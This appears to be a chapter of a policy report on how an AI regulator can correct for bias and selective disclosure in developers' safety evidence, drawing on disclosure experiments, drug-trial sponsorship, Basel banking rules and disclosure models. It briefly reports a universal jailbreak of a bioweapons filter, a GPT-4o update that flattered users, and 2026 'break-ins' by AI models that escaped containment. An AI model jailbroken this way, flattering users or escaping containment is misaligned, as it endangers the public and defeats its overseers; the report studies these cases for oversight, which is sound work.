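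People may also penalise honest advisers without meaning to. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, ran six experiments with 1,766 participants in which advisers gave good advice but had to disclose a conflict of interest. Participants trusted these advisers less and were keener to replace them, even when they had enough information to see that the advice was good. The effect was weaker when participants learned that the conflict was outside the adviser's control. Advice that went against the adviser's own interest increased trust.

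Every developer that applies for approval wants to get it, so that interest is not evidence about any one firm's character. A regulator should save its larger corrections for developers whose past figures proved too optimistic or whose arrangements create an avoidable temptation.

### Whether people correct well

Even when people know the direction of a bias, they often correct for it too little. The best-known evidence comes from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), in which 147 students acted as advisers or estimators. Advisers examined jars of coins closely and suggested a value for each. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, read the advice, and earned more for an accurate guess.

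Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in half of those groups the estimator saw a note disclosing this incentive in large bold type under the advice. The six jars held $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
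| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's average pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure led advisers to exaggerate more. Cain and colleagues suggest this was because advisers expected estimators to discount their advice and felt less guilty once they had given a warning. Estimators discounted the advice somewhat more, but the increase wasn't statistically significant and didn't make up for the extra exaggeration. Estimators also earned less, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

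The coin experiment was flawed because people tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. The average estimate under disclosure was almost exactly right, but individual estimates were more scattered and so had larger errors. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) therefore used house prices, which participants judged more accurately, in a second experiment with 261 people.

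According to Cain's dissertation, the four houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested about $236,000, and those with a disclosed one suggested about $255,000. Disclosure raised the suggested price by about $19,000, but estimators discounted it by only about $14,000 more. The estimators' pay fell from $1.37 to $0.87 a round, a statistically significant drop.

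People can't easily ignore a number once they have seen it, which is one reason a known bias is hard to correct for. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, which was then 281 million. They first suggested either 422 million or 141 million. Some students learned that the suggestion came from a person trying to push their answer up or down. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. A regulator's staff should therefore write down their own estimate of a score before they read the developer's.

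Later work has supported the finding about advisers more than the one about the people they advise. FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one successful replication of the house experiment, by Sah (2019). Advisers again gave more biased advice when they disclosed a conflict. Sah found little or no sign that disclosure made recipients less accurate or changed how much they discounted the advice, but when she pooled her results with the original ones, recipients were worse off financially with disclosure.

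Concern for reputation doesn't always prevent bias. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2021) describes an experiment with 72 people in which clients rated their advisers and used the ratings to choose between them. Advisers earned 75 cents whenever a client chose them and another 50 cents if the client then picked a particular jar. Advisers showed little bias until the experimenters disclosed the bonus, but then began to favour that jar in a way that clients found hard to detect. AI regulators are always in the position of the clients after disclosure, since everyone knows what the developer wants.

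Other experiments have found that disclosure reduces bias, for example when advisers can lose their reputation or face sanctions. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot. In one, advisers knew the true value to within a very narrow range, and feedback then exposed anyone who had gone outside it. In another, the system always punished bad advice if the client asked for a sanction. Real advisers can usually claim that they believed their advice, and often they did.

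Disclosure may also help when advisers can avoid the conflict, as *Nothing to Declare* found in three experiments with real money. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, likewise argues for resolving conflicts of interest, not just disclosing them. An AI developer will always want approval, but it can stop tying its safety staff's pay to meeting a release date.

People respond to information about a source, though perhaps not by enough. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets from 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards advice from a source that seemed poor, 37% for a neutral one and 48% for a good one. These differences are small compared with the fall from 0.80 to 0.44 in the worked example, but they don't prove that people corrected badly, because how far people should move depends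 on how much they already know.

Most of these participants were judging unfamiliar things for small sums, so a regulator's staff should do better. Cain himself expected disclosure to help experienced repeat players, including managers in government agencies, if they know how much to discount. They can learn that only from past cases.

### Corrections that rest on records

Medicine has the largest record of bias in sponsored research. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies reported favourable effectiveness results 27% more often and drew favourable conclusions 34% more often. Standard checks of study quality didn't explain the difference, so a reviewer who checked only methods would have missed the bias. Sponsored studies even did better on one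 of these checks, blinding, which means keeping participants and researchers from knowing who receives which treatment.

The review gives stronger evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size. Nineteen papers compared the size of the effects that studies reported, but their methods differed too much for Cochrane to combine the results. The evidence is weakest on harms, which matter most to a safety regulator. Only four papers covered them, and the estimate was too imprecise to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

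The comparison also doesn't separate bias from companies' choice of what to study, since they may sponsor trials of their better drugs. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided this problem by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same alternatives but had different funders. For example, the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded only by Effexor's maker, but in only one of the three with other funding. Overall, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial.

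Oostrom traced most of this effect to companies not publishing disappointing trials, and the effect was smaller after medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. A regulator that kept subtracting the original figure would have marked new trials down too far. To calculate that figure, Oostrom needed trials going back to 1969 in which parties with different interests had tested the same drugs.

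Governments correct cost forecasts for public projects in a similar way. Britain's Treasury tells officials to add an "optimism bias" uplift to early estimates, drawing on a 2002 study of 50 large projects by the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald. In 2004 the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI calculated uplifts for transport schemes. A railway needed 40% more than its forecast cost to have an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% more to have an 80% chance. The figures for roads were 15% and 32%. So a railway forecast to cost £100 million would get a budget of £140 million or £157 million, depending on how much risk of an overrun the government accepted.

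Calculating these uplifts required each past project's final cost and its forecast cost when the government decided to build. Both figures are in pounds, and every finished project has a final cost, so the bias is much easier to measure than an AI developer's. But planners who know that officials will add 40% have a reason to lower their forecasts, so somebody has to keep comparing new forecasts with new final costs.

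### Whether AI developers have a track record

Nothing comparable appears to exist for AI developers. Creating it would require specific safety claims, made before release, and later measurements of the same thing by someone other than the developer. Some recent cases show how hard it is to match the claims with the measurements.

In early 2025, Anthropic described a filter meant to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. Outsiders had attacked a prototype for more than 3,000 hours without finding a single trick that worked on all the forbidden questions. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a newer version. Within about a week, four people had passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a single trick that worked on every level. This doesn't disprove the original claim, because the public attacked a different version, which refused fewer harmless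 requests.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI later explained that its test results had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests it used to decide on release measured flattery, so marking down their scores wouldn't have revealed the problem.

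The July 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are evidence of real failures. To use them to measure bias, a regulator would need to know what each company had predicted about its ability to contain those models.

These cases can't support a rule such as "subtract 10%". They attract attention because something went wrong, and a fair record would also have to include claims that held up. A regulator can't simply count incidents either, because if L has ten times as many users as S, it will probably have more incidents even if their models are equally safe.

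A regulator could start its own record now, noting the model version, predicted result and date for each important claim. It would then have an outsider repeat the measurement. For example, L might predict that attackers will get past its safeguards in fewer than five of 100 attempts under stated conditions, and an outside team could make those attempts three months after release.

Even a short record of checked reports helps. In the earlier example, a report from a developer whose bias had a standard deviation of ten points received a weight of 0.44. If the regulator learns the true score behind one earlier report with the same bias, the next report's weight rises to 0.69. With four such checks, it rises to 0.76. One checked report therefore raises the weight more than any number of unchecked ones, which could never raise it above 0.50.

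This also gives S a way to catch up. S has no earlier models, but the regulator can pick one of its five results at random and measure the same thing precisely. If the same bias affects all five, the gap between S's result and the regulator's helps correct the other four. The regulator should trust L more for its longer history only where somebody has checked that history. It also shouldn't apply a correction based on L's mistakes to S, because it can't tell from the industry's average bias how far one firm departs from it.

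### Choosing a correction, a bound or no reliance

After writing down their own estimate, the reviewer should ask whether the report would have been noticeably worse if the model were unsafe. If not, the reviewer should not rely on the reported figure. If so, how to treat the figure depends on what the regulator knows about the bias.

| What the regulator knows | Treatment | If L reports a safety score of 80 |
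|---|---|---|
| Direction and typical size, from checked reports on similar models | Correct: subtract the average overstatement, then apply the weight | If past scores were about ten points too high, start from 70 |
| Direction and a credible maximum size | Bound on both sides | If no overstatement could plausibly exceed 15 points, treat the score as between 65 and 80 |
| Direction only | Bound on one side | Treat 80 as the most the model could deserve |
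| Neither direction nor size | No reliance | Judge the model on other evidence |

The bounds should be somewhat wider to allow for noise. A two-sided bound can be enough for a decision even if it is wide. If the regulator requires a score of 60 and the true score is between 65 and 80, the model passes. If the regulator is confident only that L doesn't understate its scores, L's reported score is an upper bound, which can show that the model fails but not that it passes. A reported score of 55 would therefore fail.

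For most AI safety claims in late 2026, a regulator can probably justify no more than a bound. It should use a numerical correction only for measurements that have been repeated several times, such as refusal rates on a fixed set of requests, and shouldn't extend that correction to a different kind of claim. L's reported refusal rates may be three points too high while its forecasts of future abilities are off by much more.

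The regulator should tell developers how it calculates a correction and let them challenge the record behind it. Developers could game a published method, so the regulator needs to keep checking randomly chosen results. If L's reported scores rise by ten points soon after the regulator starts subtracting ten, and outside tests show no improvement, the regulator should stop subtracting and go back to a bound.

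## Comparing submissions from large and small developers

When a regulator compares submissions from a large developer and a small one, the large developer's will usually look better. Its model may really be safer, but the developer may also just have tested its model more or hired better writers. Extra tests justify more confidence in a model without making it safer, while better writing neither justifies more confidence nor makes the model safer.

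### What a clean record proves

Suppose a large developer attacks its own model's safeguards 30,000 times, a small one attacks its model's safeguards 300 times, and no attack succeeds. Both can truthfully report a failure rate of zero, but the large developer has much stronger evidence that its safeguards work.

If a model's true failure rate is q, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound, the regulator finds the q at which this chance drops to 5%. This value is very close to 3 ÷ n. At that confidence level, L has shown that its model fails at most about once in 10,000 attempts, and S has shown that its model fails at most about once in 100.

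S's model could still be the safer one. If both models have a true failure rate of one in 20,000 attempts, S has a 98.5% chance of a clean record and L has only a 22% chance, because L tested its model many more times. A regulator that only counts failures will therefore penalize L for testing thoroughly.

| Developer and result | Failure rate in the tests | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| S: no failures in 300 | 0 | 1 in 100 |
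| L: no failures in 30,000 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| L: one failure in 30,000 | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 6,300 |
| L: three failures in 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3,900 |

Even with three failures, L has a far better bound than S has with none.

These bounds assume that the trials are independent, and L's may not be. L's staff might have thought of 300 attacks and had software reword each one 100 times. If rewording never changes whether an attack works, L has learned no more than S. If the results for different wordings of the same attack have a correlation of 0.5, a rule of thumb from survey statistics treats the 30,000 trials as equivalent to about 600 independent ones, and L's bound is then about 1 in 200. When a developer reports a large number of trials, the regulator should ask how many different attack ideas they tested.

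Automated trials are also cheap. If each costs €0.10 in computing, S could run 30,000 for €3,000, so a regulator has little reason to excuse S from running them. S's main disadvantage is that it has fewer people to think of new attacks. The regulator could reduce this disadvantage by running the same attacks on both models and keeping some of them secret, so that neither company can train its model to resist those.

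### The best of many results

Extra tests can mislead a regulator that sees only the best results. Suppose a small developer and a large one each submit a model with a true safety score of 50, and the regulator requires 60. Each test run has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of five points. If the small developer runs the test ten times and the large one runs it 100 times, their best scores will average about 57.7 and 62.5, so on average only the large developer's best score will meet the requirement.

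| Runs | Average best score | Chance that the best score is at least 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 2% |
| 5 | 55.8 | 11% |
| 10 | 57.7 | 21% |
| 40 | 60.8 | 60% |
| 100 | 62.5 | 90% |

If a small developer can afford one evaluation run and a large one can afford 100, the large developer will almost certainly have at least one passing score to show, even if its model is just as unsafe.

L can benefit from this without meaning to deceive anyone. Developers often train several versions of a model and release the one that does best in tests. This is sensible, but that version probably did best partly through luck. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which compares nine developers, records that Anthropic and OpenAI ran their biological tests on several versions of a model. Testing several versions is a good way to find dangerous abilities, but the regulator needs to know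 which version produced each result.

If the regulator knows the number of runs, it can correct for the selection of the best score. A best score of 62 from ten runs suggests a true score of about 54, and the same score from 100 runs suggests one just under 50. It is simpler to rerun the test on the version L wants to release, because luck in the first run doesn't carry over to the second. This works even if L has lied about how many runs it made, but some tests are too slow or expensive to repeat, and for those the regulator has to rely on registration and logs.

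### How to read silence

A developer that submits no result for some test may never have run it, or may be hiding a bad score. Grossman's argument that sellers will disclose everything doesn't apply here, because his buyer knows that the seller has the information. Gao (2023), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, summarises how Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) modelled a buyer who isn't sure whether the seller has it. Sellers with results above some threshold disclose them, while those with results below it stay silent, and the buyer can't distinguish them from sellers who have nothing to disclose.

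The disclosure threshold can be calculated exactly in a simple case. Suppose a model's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and its developer has no result with probability p. Let s be the quality the regulator assumes when a developer discloses nothing. A developer will disclose a result above s and withhold one below it.

The silent developers are then a mixture. A share p of all developers have no result, and their models have an average quality of ½. A share (1 − p)s have a bad result that they are hiding, and their models have an average quality of s/2. If the regulator's assumption is correct on average, then:

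s = [p × ½ + (1 − p)s × s/2] ÷ [p + (1 − p)s]

This rearranges to (1 − p)s² + 2ps − p = 0, and the positive solution is:

s = √p ÷ (1 + √p)

The large developer, L, can afford most tests, so suppose its p is 0.1. For the small developer, S, suppose p is 0.5, or 0.8 if the regulator excuses small firms from testing.

| Chance of having no result (p) | Value of silence (s) | Silent developers who are hiding a result | Average gain from having a result |
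|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (L) | 0.24 | 68% | 0.29 |
| 0.5 (S) | 0.41 | 29% | 0.17 |
| 0.8 (S, if excused) | 0.47 | 11% | 0.14 |

The regulator is right to be more suspicious of L's silence than of S's, but this lets S hide results that L would disclose. If both companies test their models and find a quality of 0.30, L will disclose the result because it would score only 0.24 by staying silent, while S will stay silent and score 0.41. If the regulator excuses small firms from testing, S can hide any result below 0.47, which is nearly the whole bottom half of the scale. Excusing S also gives it less reason to test, because the average gain from having a result falls from 0.17 to 0.14.

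As in the earlier example of five safety grades, this puts honest small firms at a disadvantage. Their untested models are worth 0.50 on average, but the regulator values them at 0.41. A regulator that wants to treat such firms fairly should ask them to prove that they ran no test, for example with their computing logs. It can then give the average value to models from firms that prove this, and be much more suspicious of other firms that report no result. For important risks, it should still have the test done, so that firms gain nothing by not testing.

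Each company's value of p should also vary with the test. S can easily afford an automated test, so its silence about one should count against it almost as much as L's would. Its silence about an eight-week laboratory trial should count against it much less.

### Trimmed datasets

A developer can also submit only part of a dataset, and Gao studied what happens when the regulator doesn't know the full dataset's size. In one of Gao's examples, results come in four types. A good product yields 60, 20, 10 and 10% of each type, and a poor one yields 40, 20, 30 and 10%. Suppose L has a poor model and 1,500 results, while S has a good model and 1,000 results.

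| Type of result | All of L's results | What L submits | What S has and submits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| B | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| C | 450 | 100 | 100 |
| D | 150 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

L dropped 500 results, which made its submission identical to S's. L needed one and a half times as much data as S to do this, because type A results are one and a half times as common with a good model. The regulator cannot tell from the submission that L left any results out.

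The regulator can only respond by doubting every developer with a small dataset. In another of Gao's examples, good and poor products are equally common and the size of the full dataset varies. If the largest possible dataset has 3,000 results, a file of fewer than 1,000 good-looking results has only a 31% chance of coming from a good product, less than the 50% the regulator would have assumed before opening the file. With 1,500 results, the chance rises to 57%. More than 2,000 results prove the product is good, because the developer of a poor one would have needed more than 3,000 to produce the same file.

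Trimming therefore helps developers with a lot of data and a poor model, and hurts honest developers with a good model and little data. The problem shrinks as the regulator grows more certain of how much data each developer has, and disappears if the regulator knows the exact amount. S therefore has more to gain than L from a rule that makes both prove how many results they hold, and S has fewer records to produce. In Gao's model, senders can drop results without penalty, but fines would discourage some trimming.

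Watching developers more closely may leave regulators worse off. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) models a sender who pays to gather evidence and pays again to have it certified. In the model, being able to watch the sender gather evidence never helps the receiver and often hurts. A sender who wants to avoid bad news can credibly choose to learn nothing if the receiver is watching, but is tempted to look if nobody is, which benefits the receiver. The receiver also does better when certification costs the sender a little than when it is free, so paying S's whole certification bill could backfire.

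Both results hold only if the sender is free to run no tests. If a regulator requires a minimum list of tests, it can monitor those closely without discouraging developers from running them. Close monitoring could still discourage optional tests, so the regulator could open their automatic logs only when it has a specific concern.

### What rankings of AI developers measure

When outsiders compare AI developers, it is hard to tell how much of the difference between companies comes from safety and how much from documentation. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation specialising in AI risk management, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

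Developer size was a poor predictor of these scores. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, came third with 24%, ahead of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. But three smaller developers, Magic, Naver and Cohere, ranked last.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, looked at a wider range of evidence. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including test results, incidents and whistleblower protection. The institute also sent each company a survey.

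| Developer | Framework score from Stelling and colleagues | Overall grade from Future of Life Institute | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | Yes |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | No framework | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | D− | No |
| xAI | 16% | F | No |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F | No |
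| Mistral | No framework | F | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Answering was itself one of the indicators, and the answers gave the experts more to credit. Careful companies may also be more willing to answer. The institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume companies' official reports are true.

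Lack of money doesn't explain all of the silence. Alibaba Cloud belongs to one of China's largest companies, and xAI had answered the survey in earlier years. Another possible explanation for the Chinese companies is that they follow government standards, including drafts that aren't yet in force, and have less reason than American companies to publish voluntary commitments.

Mistral raised a different objection, telling the news agency AFP that the index doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral publishes models that anyone can download and modify, so some safeguards that work for a closed model may not make sense for it. But Z.ai also publishes such models and answered the survey.

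The institute used public safety benchmarks, which use the same questions for every company's model. Alibaba Cloud's results were better than expected, while Mistral's were weak. Neither company had published results on biological or cyber risks for its model, so a regulator who had only their documents, and not these outside tests, would have had trouble telling the two apart.

Stelling and colleagues tried to avoid favouring large companies by ignoring research papers and the reports released with each model, since large companies publish more of both. The disadvantage is that their scores measure only what companies promise. xAI, for example, had committed to share its evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the usual report. A company with good practices and a short framework can also score lower than one with worse practices and a detailed framework. This may be why Meta scored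 slightly higher than Google DeepMind on frameworks but well below it in the institute's index.

SaferAI also disclosed that it helped write G42's framework. Good advice may have made G42 safer, or G42's advisers may have known what the assessors wanted to read. A regulator that helps S with its submission will have the same difficulty judging the result.

A company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. All 12 are public, so the small developer could quickly copy the best passages. The regulator should give little credit for the text alone and ask for evidence that the developer has used the procedures, such as the minutes of a meeting at which someone delayed a release. It could also put both companies' results into a standard form and have a reviewer assess them without knowing which company they came from. If the large developer's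 lead then disappears, it probably came from presentation.

### The price of strong evidence

Small developers have the greatest difficulty with tests that need human participants, which can require substantial resources. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants worked on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some safeguards switched off.

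Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, for a total of about 22,600 hours, or 13 years of full-time work for one person. At €25 an hour, their time alone would cost about €570,000. The organisers also needed a secure laboratory, supplies and staff who didn't know which group each sample came from. S, with eight people working on safety, could not run a trial like this on its own.

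Even so, the main result was inconclusive. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The organisers had expected about 40% to succeed with AI and 19% without it. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The result was compatible with any effect between cutting a novice's chance of success to a quarter and multiplying it by 2.6. So this trial, like L's in the earlier biology example, can't show that AI doesn't help.

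Other results from the trial suggest that AI did help somewhat. Of the people with AI, 69% succeeded in keeping human cells alive, compared with 55% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Measuring progress step by step gets more information from the same number of people, which matters most to a developer that can't afford many participants.

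Strong evidence also goes out of date quickly. The trial ended in August 2025, and the results came out six months later. The models participants used are now well over a year old, and Hong and colleagues warned against using the results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. If L submits an expensive trial of an old model and S submits a cheap test of its current one, the regulator shouldn't assume the trial is more relevant.

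Several developers could share the work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped to fund this trial, which covered the models of three companies. But participants could switch between models, so the results don't show how much any one model helped. A trial that gave each group a single model would need more people. Testing four models against the internet alone would take five groups, or 385 participants with 77 in each group. S would still pay much less for a place in that trial than for its own trial, because all four developers would share the laboratory and the comparison group.

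### When large firms measure their own risk

Banking shows what can happen when large firms may use their own methods and small ones may not. Regulators require banks to hold capital, money from their owners that can absorb losses. From 2007, international rules known as Basel II offered two ways to calculate how much. Under the first, regulators set the amount for each type of loan. Under the second, a bank used its own models to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting, and the lower the estimate, the less capital it needed.

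Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied 1,603 German banks. A bank needed an expensive risk management system to get permission to use its own models, and only 45 banks, mostly the largest, chose to use their own. Those 45 made about half of the loans.

The banks moved their loans to the new method in stages, as regulators approved each model. For several years, therefore, one bank's estimate for a borrower might determine how much capital it needed, while another bank's estimate for the same borrower didn't yet affect its capital requirement. Behn and colleagues compared such estimates from the same year and found that the ones that affected capital were 22 to 29% lower.

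The banks' estimates of default risk were also lower than the actual default rates. Among the loans that banks rated safest, the average estimated chance of default was 0.06%, but 0.53% of borrowers defaulted. If the banks had used actual default rates for all the loans they assessed with their own models, they would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for the part without collateral. They also charged higher interest on these loans than on loans assessed with the standard method, which suggests that they knew about the risk.

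Experience may explain some differences between large and small firms, but it doesn't fit these estimates. Large banks had years of data, which should have made their estimates more accurate, and regulators approved the best-supported models first. The pattern also held in every year up to 2012, through a downturn and a recovery, so a recession doesn't explain it. The error was worse for loans made after the reform, so banks didn't simply lower their estimates for existing loans when the method changed. The incentive may therefore have affected which warning signs staff recorded, without anyone falsifying a figure.

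Among the 45 banks, those short of capital understated risk more. Larger banks understated it less, but size wasn't the main problem. An AI regulator should therefore consider both a developer's size and how much it needs a favourable result. A large company about to run out of money may be less reliable than a small one that isn't.

The reform also helped large banks grow. Those that used their own models increased their lending by about 9% relative to the other banks. Lending by the two groups had grown at similar rates before the reform, so the large banks weren't just continuing an earlier trend. Cheaper capital is a likely reason, though other changes around the financial crisis may have contributed.

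The advantages of large firms in American drug approval are harder to interpret. In the 1990s the economist Mary Olson found that characteristics of the applicant, as well as of the drug, helped explain how long the FDA took. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter later argued that a regulator can favour established firms even if no firm has captured it. A regulator that knows a company well is less uncertain about the company's next product and has less reason to wait. Companies that apply frequently also learn what reviewers want to see.

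An AI regulator can check its decisions for this pattern by separating the time it spends reviewing from the time it spends waiting for the developer to answer questions. Suppose it approves L's models in 90 days, including 20 days of waiting, and S's in 150 days, including 70 days of waiting. Its own work took 70 days for L and 80 for S, so most of the gap comes from S's inexperience, and clearer instructions would help S more than a faster review. The regulator should also compare how the approved models behave after release. If L's models cause more trouble than S's for the same amount of use, it has probably been trusting L too much.

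Banking regulators eventually limited how much a bank could gain from using its own models. Under the final version of Basel III, the next set of international rules, a bank must hold at least 72.5% of the total capital the standard method would require, even if its own models give a lower figure.

A regulator could do something similar for AI by running a common set of tests on every model and using the results to set a standard level of safeguards. L could submit its own tests to argue for lighter safeguards, but only down to a fixed limit. If the common tests called for eight weeks of restricted release, L's evidence might reduce that to six. The regulator should give full weight to evidence from any source that a model is more dangerous than the common tests suggest.

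This would protect S from having to compete with tests it can't afford, and the public from L's mistakes, but it would impose some unnecessary safeguards on L whenever L's tests were right. AI safeguards can't be measured in a common unit, as capital can in euros, so the regulator would have to choose a limit for each kind of safeguard. The regulator would also have to replace the common tests regularly, because developers would learn to pass them.

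## Getting independent and opposing opinions

Common tests cover only the risks somebody thought to test for, so a regulator will sometimes want another opinion. It can turn to government testers, to external evaluators whom the developer pays, to the developer's opponents, or to employees of the developer who act on the regulator's behalf.

| Source | What it knows | What it wants | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
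| Government testers | Models from several developers, as far as each developer or the law lets them look | To find serious risks, and to keep their access | Taxpayers |
| Paid external evaluators | Testing methods, and whatever the contract lets them see | A good reputation, and the next contract | Usually the developer |
| Rival developers | How such models are built and where they tend to fail | To slow a competitor without attracting new rules themselves | Themselves |
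| Campaign groups | Published evidence, and what insiders tell them | Stricter rules and public attention | Donors |
| The developer's staff acting for the regulator | Nearly everything | To do the job properly, and to keep it | The developer |

The people who know most about a developer's systems are paid by the developer, and more independent people usually have less access to information. Campaign groups are at least hard to influence with money. *Activists versus Captured Regulators* (Daubanes and Rochet, 2013) assumes that money doesn't influence activists, and studies what they do in an industry that has captured its regulator.

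### Why opposed advisers can reveal more

In the earlier cheap talk example, a developer with a bias of 0.05 could credibly say only that its model's safety was low, medium or high. *A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) adds a second expert, who speaks after the first. Consulting the second expert always helps if the two are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased in the same direction.

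Suppose a developer and a critic both know a model's true safety. The developer wants the regulator to allow 0.05 more freedom than that figure, and the critic wants 0.05 less. The regulator accepts the developer's figure unless the critic proposes one at least 0.10 lower, in which case it uses the critic's. If the true figure is 0.50 and the developer reports it, the critic would prefer 0.45 but can propose nothing above 0.40. Since 0.40 is as far from 0.45 as 0.50 is, the critic has no reason to object. If the developer reports 0.60, the critic can object and get exactly 0.45. The developer wanted 0.55, so it would have done better by truthfully reporting 0.50.

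This rule fails near the bottom of the scale, because a critic can't propose a figure 0.10 below a claim of 0.08. Krishna and Morgan found that one round of advice never reveals everything, but that a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal can. But they assume that both experts know the truth and that the regulator knows how biased each expert is. A campaign group that has never had access to the AI model doesn't know the truth, and the regulator may not know how biased the group is.

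Advisers who argue opposite sides may also look harder for evidence. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) compares one investigator who looks for evidence on both sides with two who each argue for one side. If the single investigator's reward depends on changing the decision, then after finding a reason to approve, they gain nothing by finding a reason to refuse, because the two would cancel out. Two advocates avoid this problem because each is rewarded for winning. Each may hide evidence that hurts their own side, but the other has a reason to find it.

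A regulator could give one outside team a budget to find reasons to refuse a model, and pay it more for each serious fault that others can reproduce. The team would probably search harder than a neutral reviewer on a flat fee. But it would have little reason to report that the safeguards worked well, so the regulator would still need to hear the developer's side.

An adviser can usefully disagree with a regulator while wanting the same outcome. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2007) models advisers who share the decision-maker's goals but start with different beliefs. An adviser who disagrees more gathers more information in the hope of changing the decision-maker's mind, but reveals less of it. Even so, the best adviser for the decision-maker is one who disagrees at least somewhat. So a regulator that tends to trust a developer's safeguards should probably consult someone who doubts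 them, and ask for that person's complete results.

### When a second voice adds little

Two advisers can seem opposed but still want the same answer to the question that matters. A large developer, L, would like a fault in the model of a small rival, S, to delay that model's release. But L won't mention a fault that its own model shares, for the reason Milgrom and Roberts gave. Two external evaluators who both hope for L's next contract also share an interest in pleasing L, so hiring the second may add little beyond a check of the first one's calculations.

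Disclosing evidence can also be a burden, because a party might have to pay lawyers to prepare it or risk revealing a trade secret. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) studied parties who each hold different evidence and can stay silent but can't lie. They found that when disclosure is a burden, each party discloses less if another may speak, even if the two are opponents.

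Suppose L has evidence that would make the regulator 60% confident that its model is safe, while silence would leave the regulator at 50%. If the drawbacks of disclosure exactly offset the value to L of those ten points, L is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. Suppose a critic will also testify. L believes its own evidence, so it expects the critic's evidence to move the regulator towards 60% on average even if L stays silent, say from 50% to 55%. Disclosure would then gain L only five points, so it stays silent. The regulator gets the critic's evidence but not L's, and can end up worse off than if it had consulted L alone.

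If hiding evidence costs more than disclosing it, the effect reverses, and an extra sender always helps. Suppose the regulator would end up at 40% if L disclosed its evidence and at 50% if L stayed silent, but hiding the evidence carries an expected fine worth ten points. L is again indifferent. If a critic is likely to bring the regulator down to 45% anyway, hiding gains L only five points and still risks the fine, so L discloses.

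A regulator should therefore penalize developers for withholding evidence before it invites critics. The EU's fines for incomplete answers help, but only where the Commission has asked for the evidence. The regulator can also accept raw files and protect trade secrets to make disclosure less burdensome. Reducing the burden without removing it may not be enough, though. Kartik and colleagues found that when several parties supply evidence, this can even leave the decision-maker worse off.

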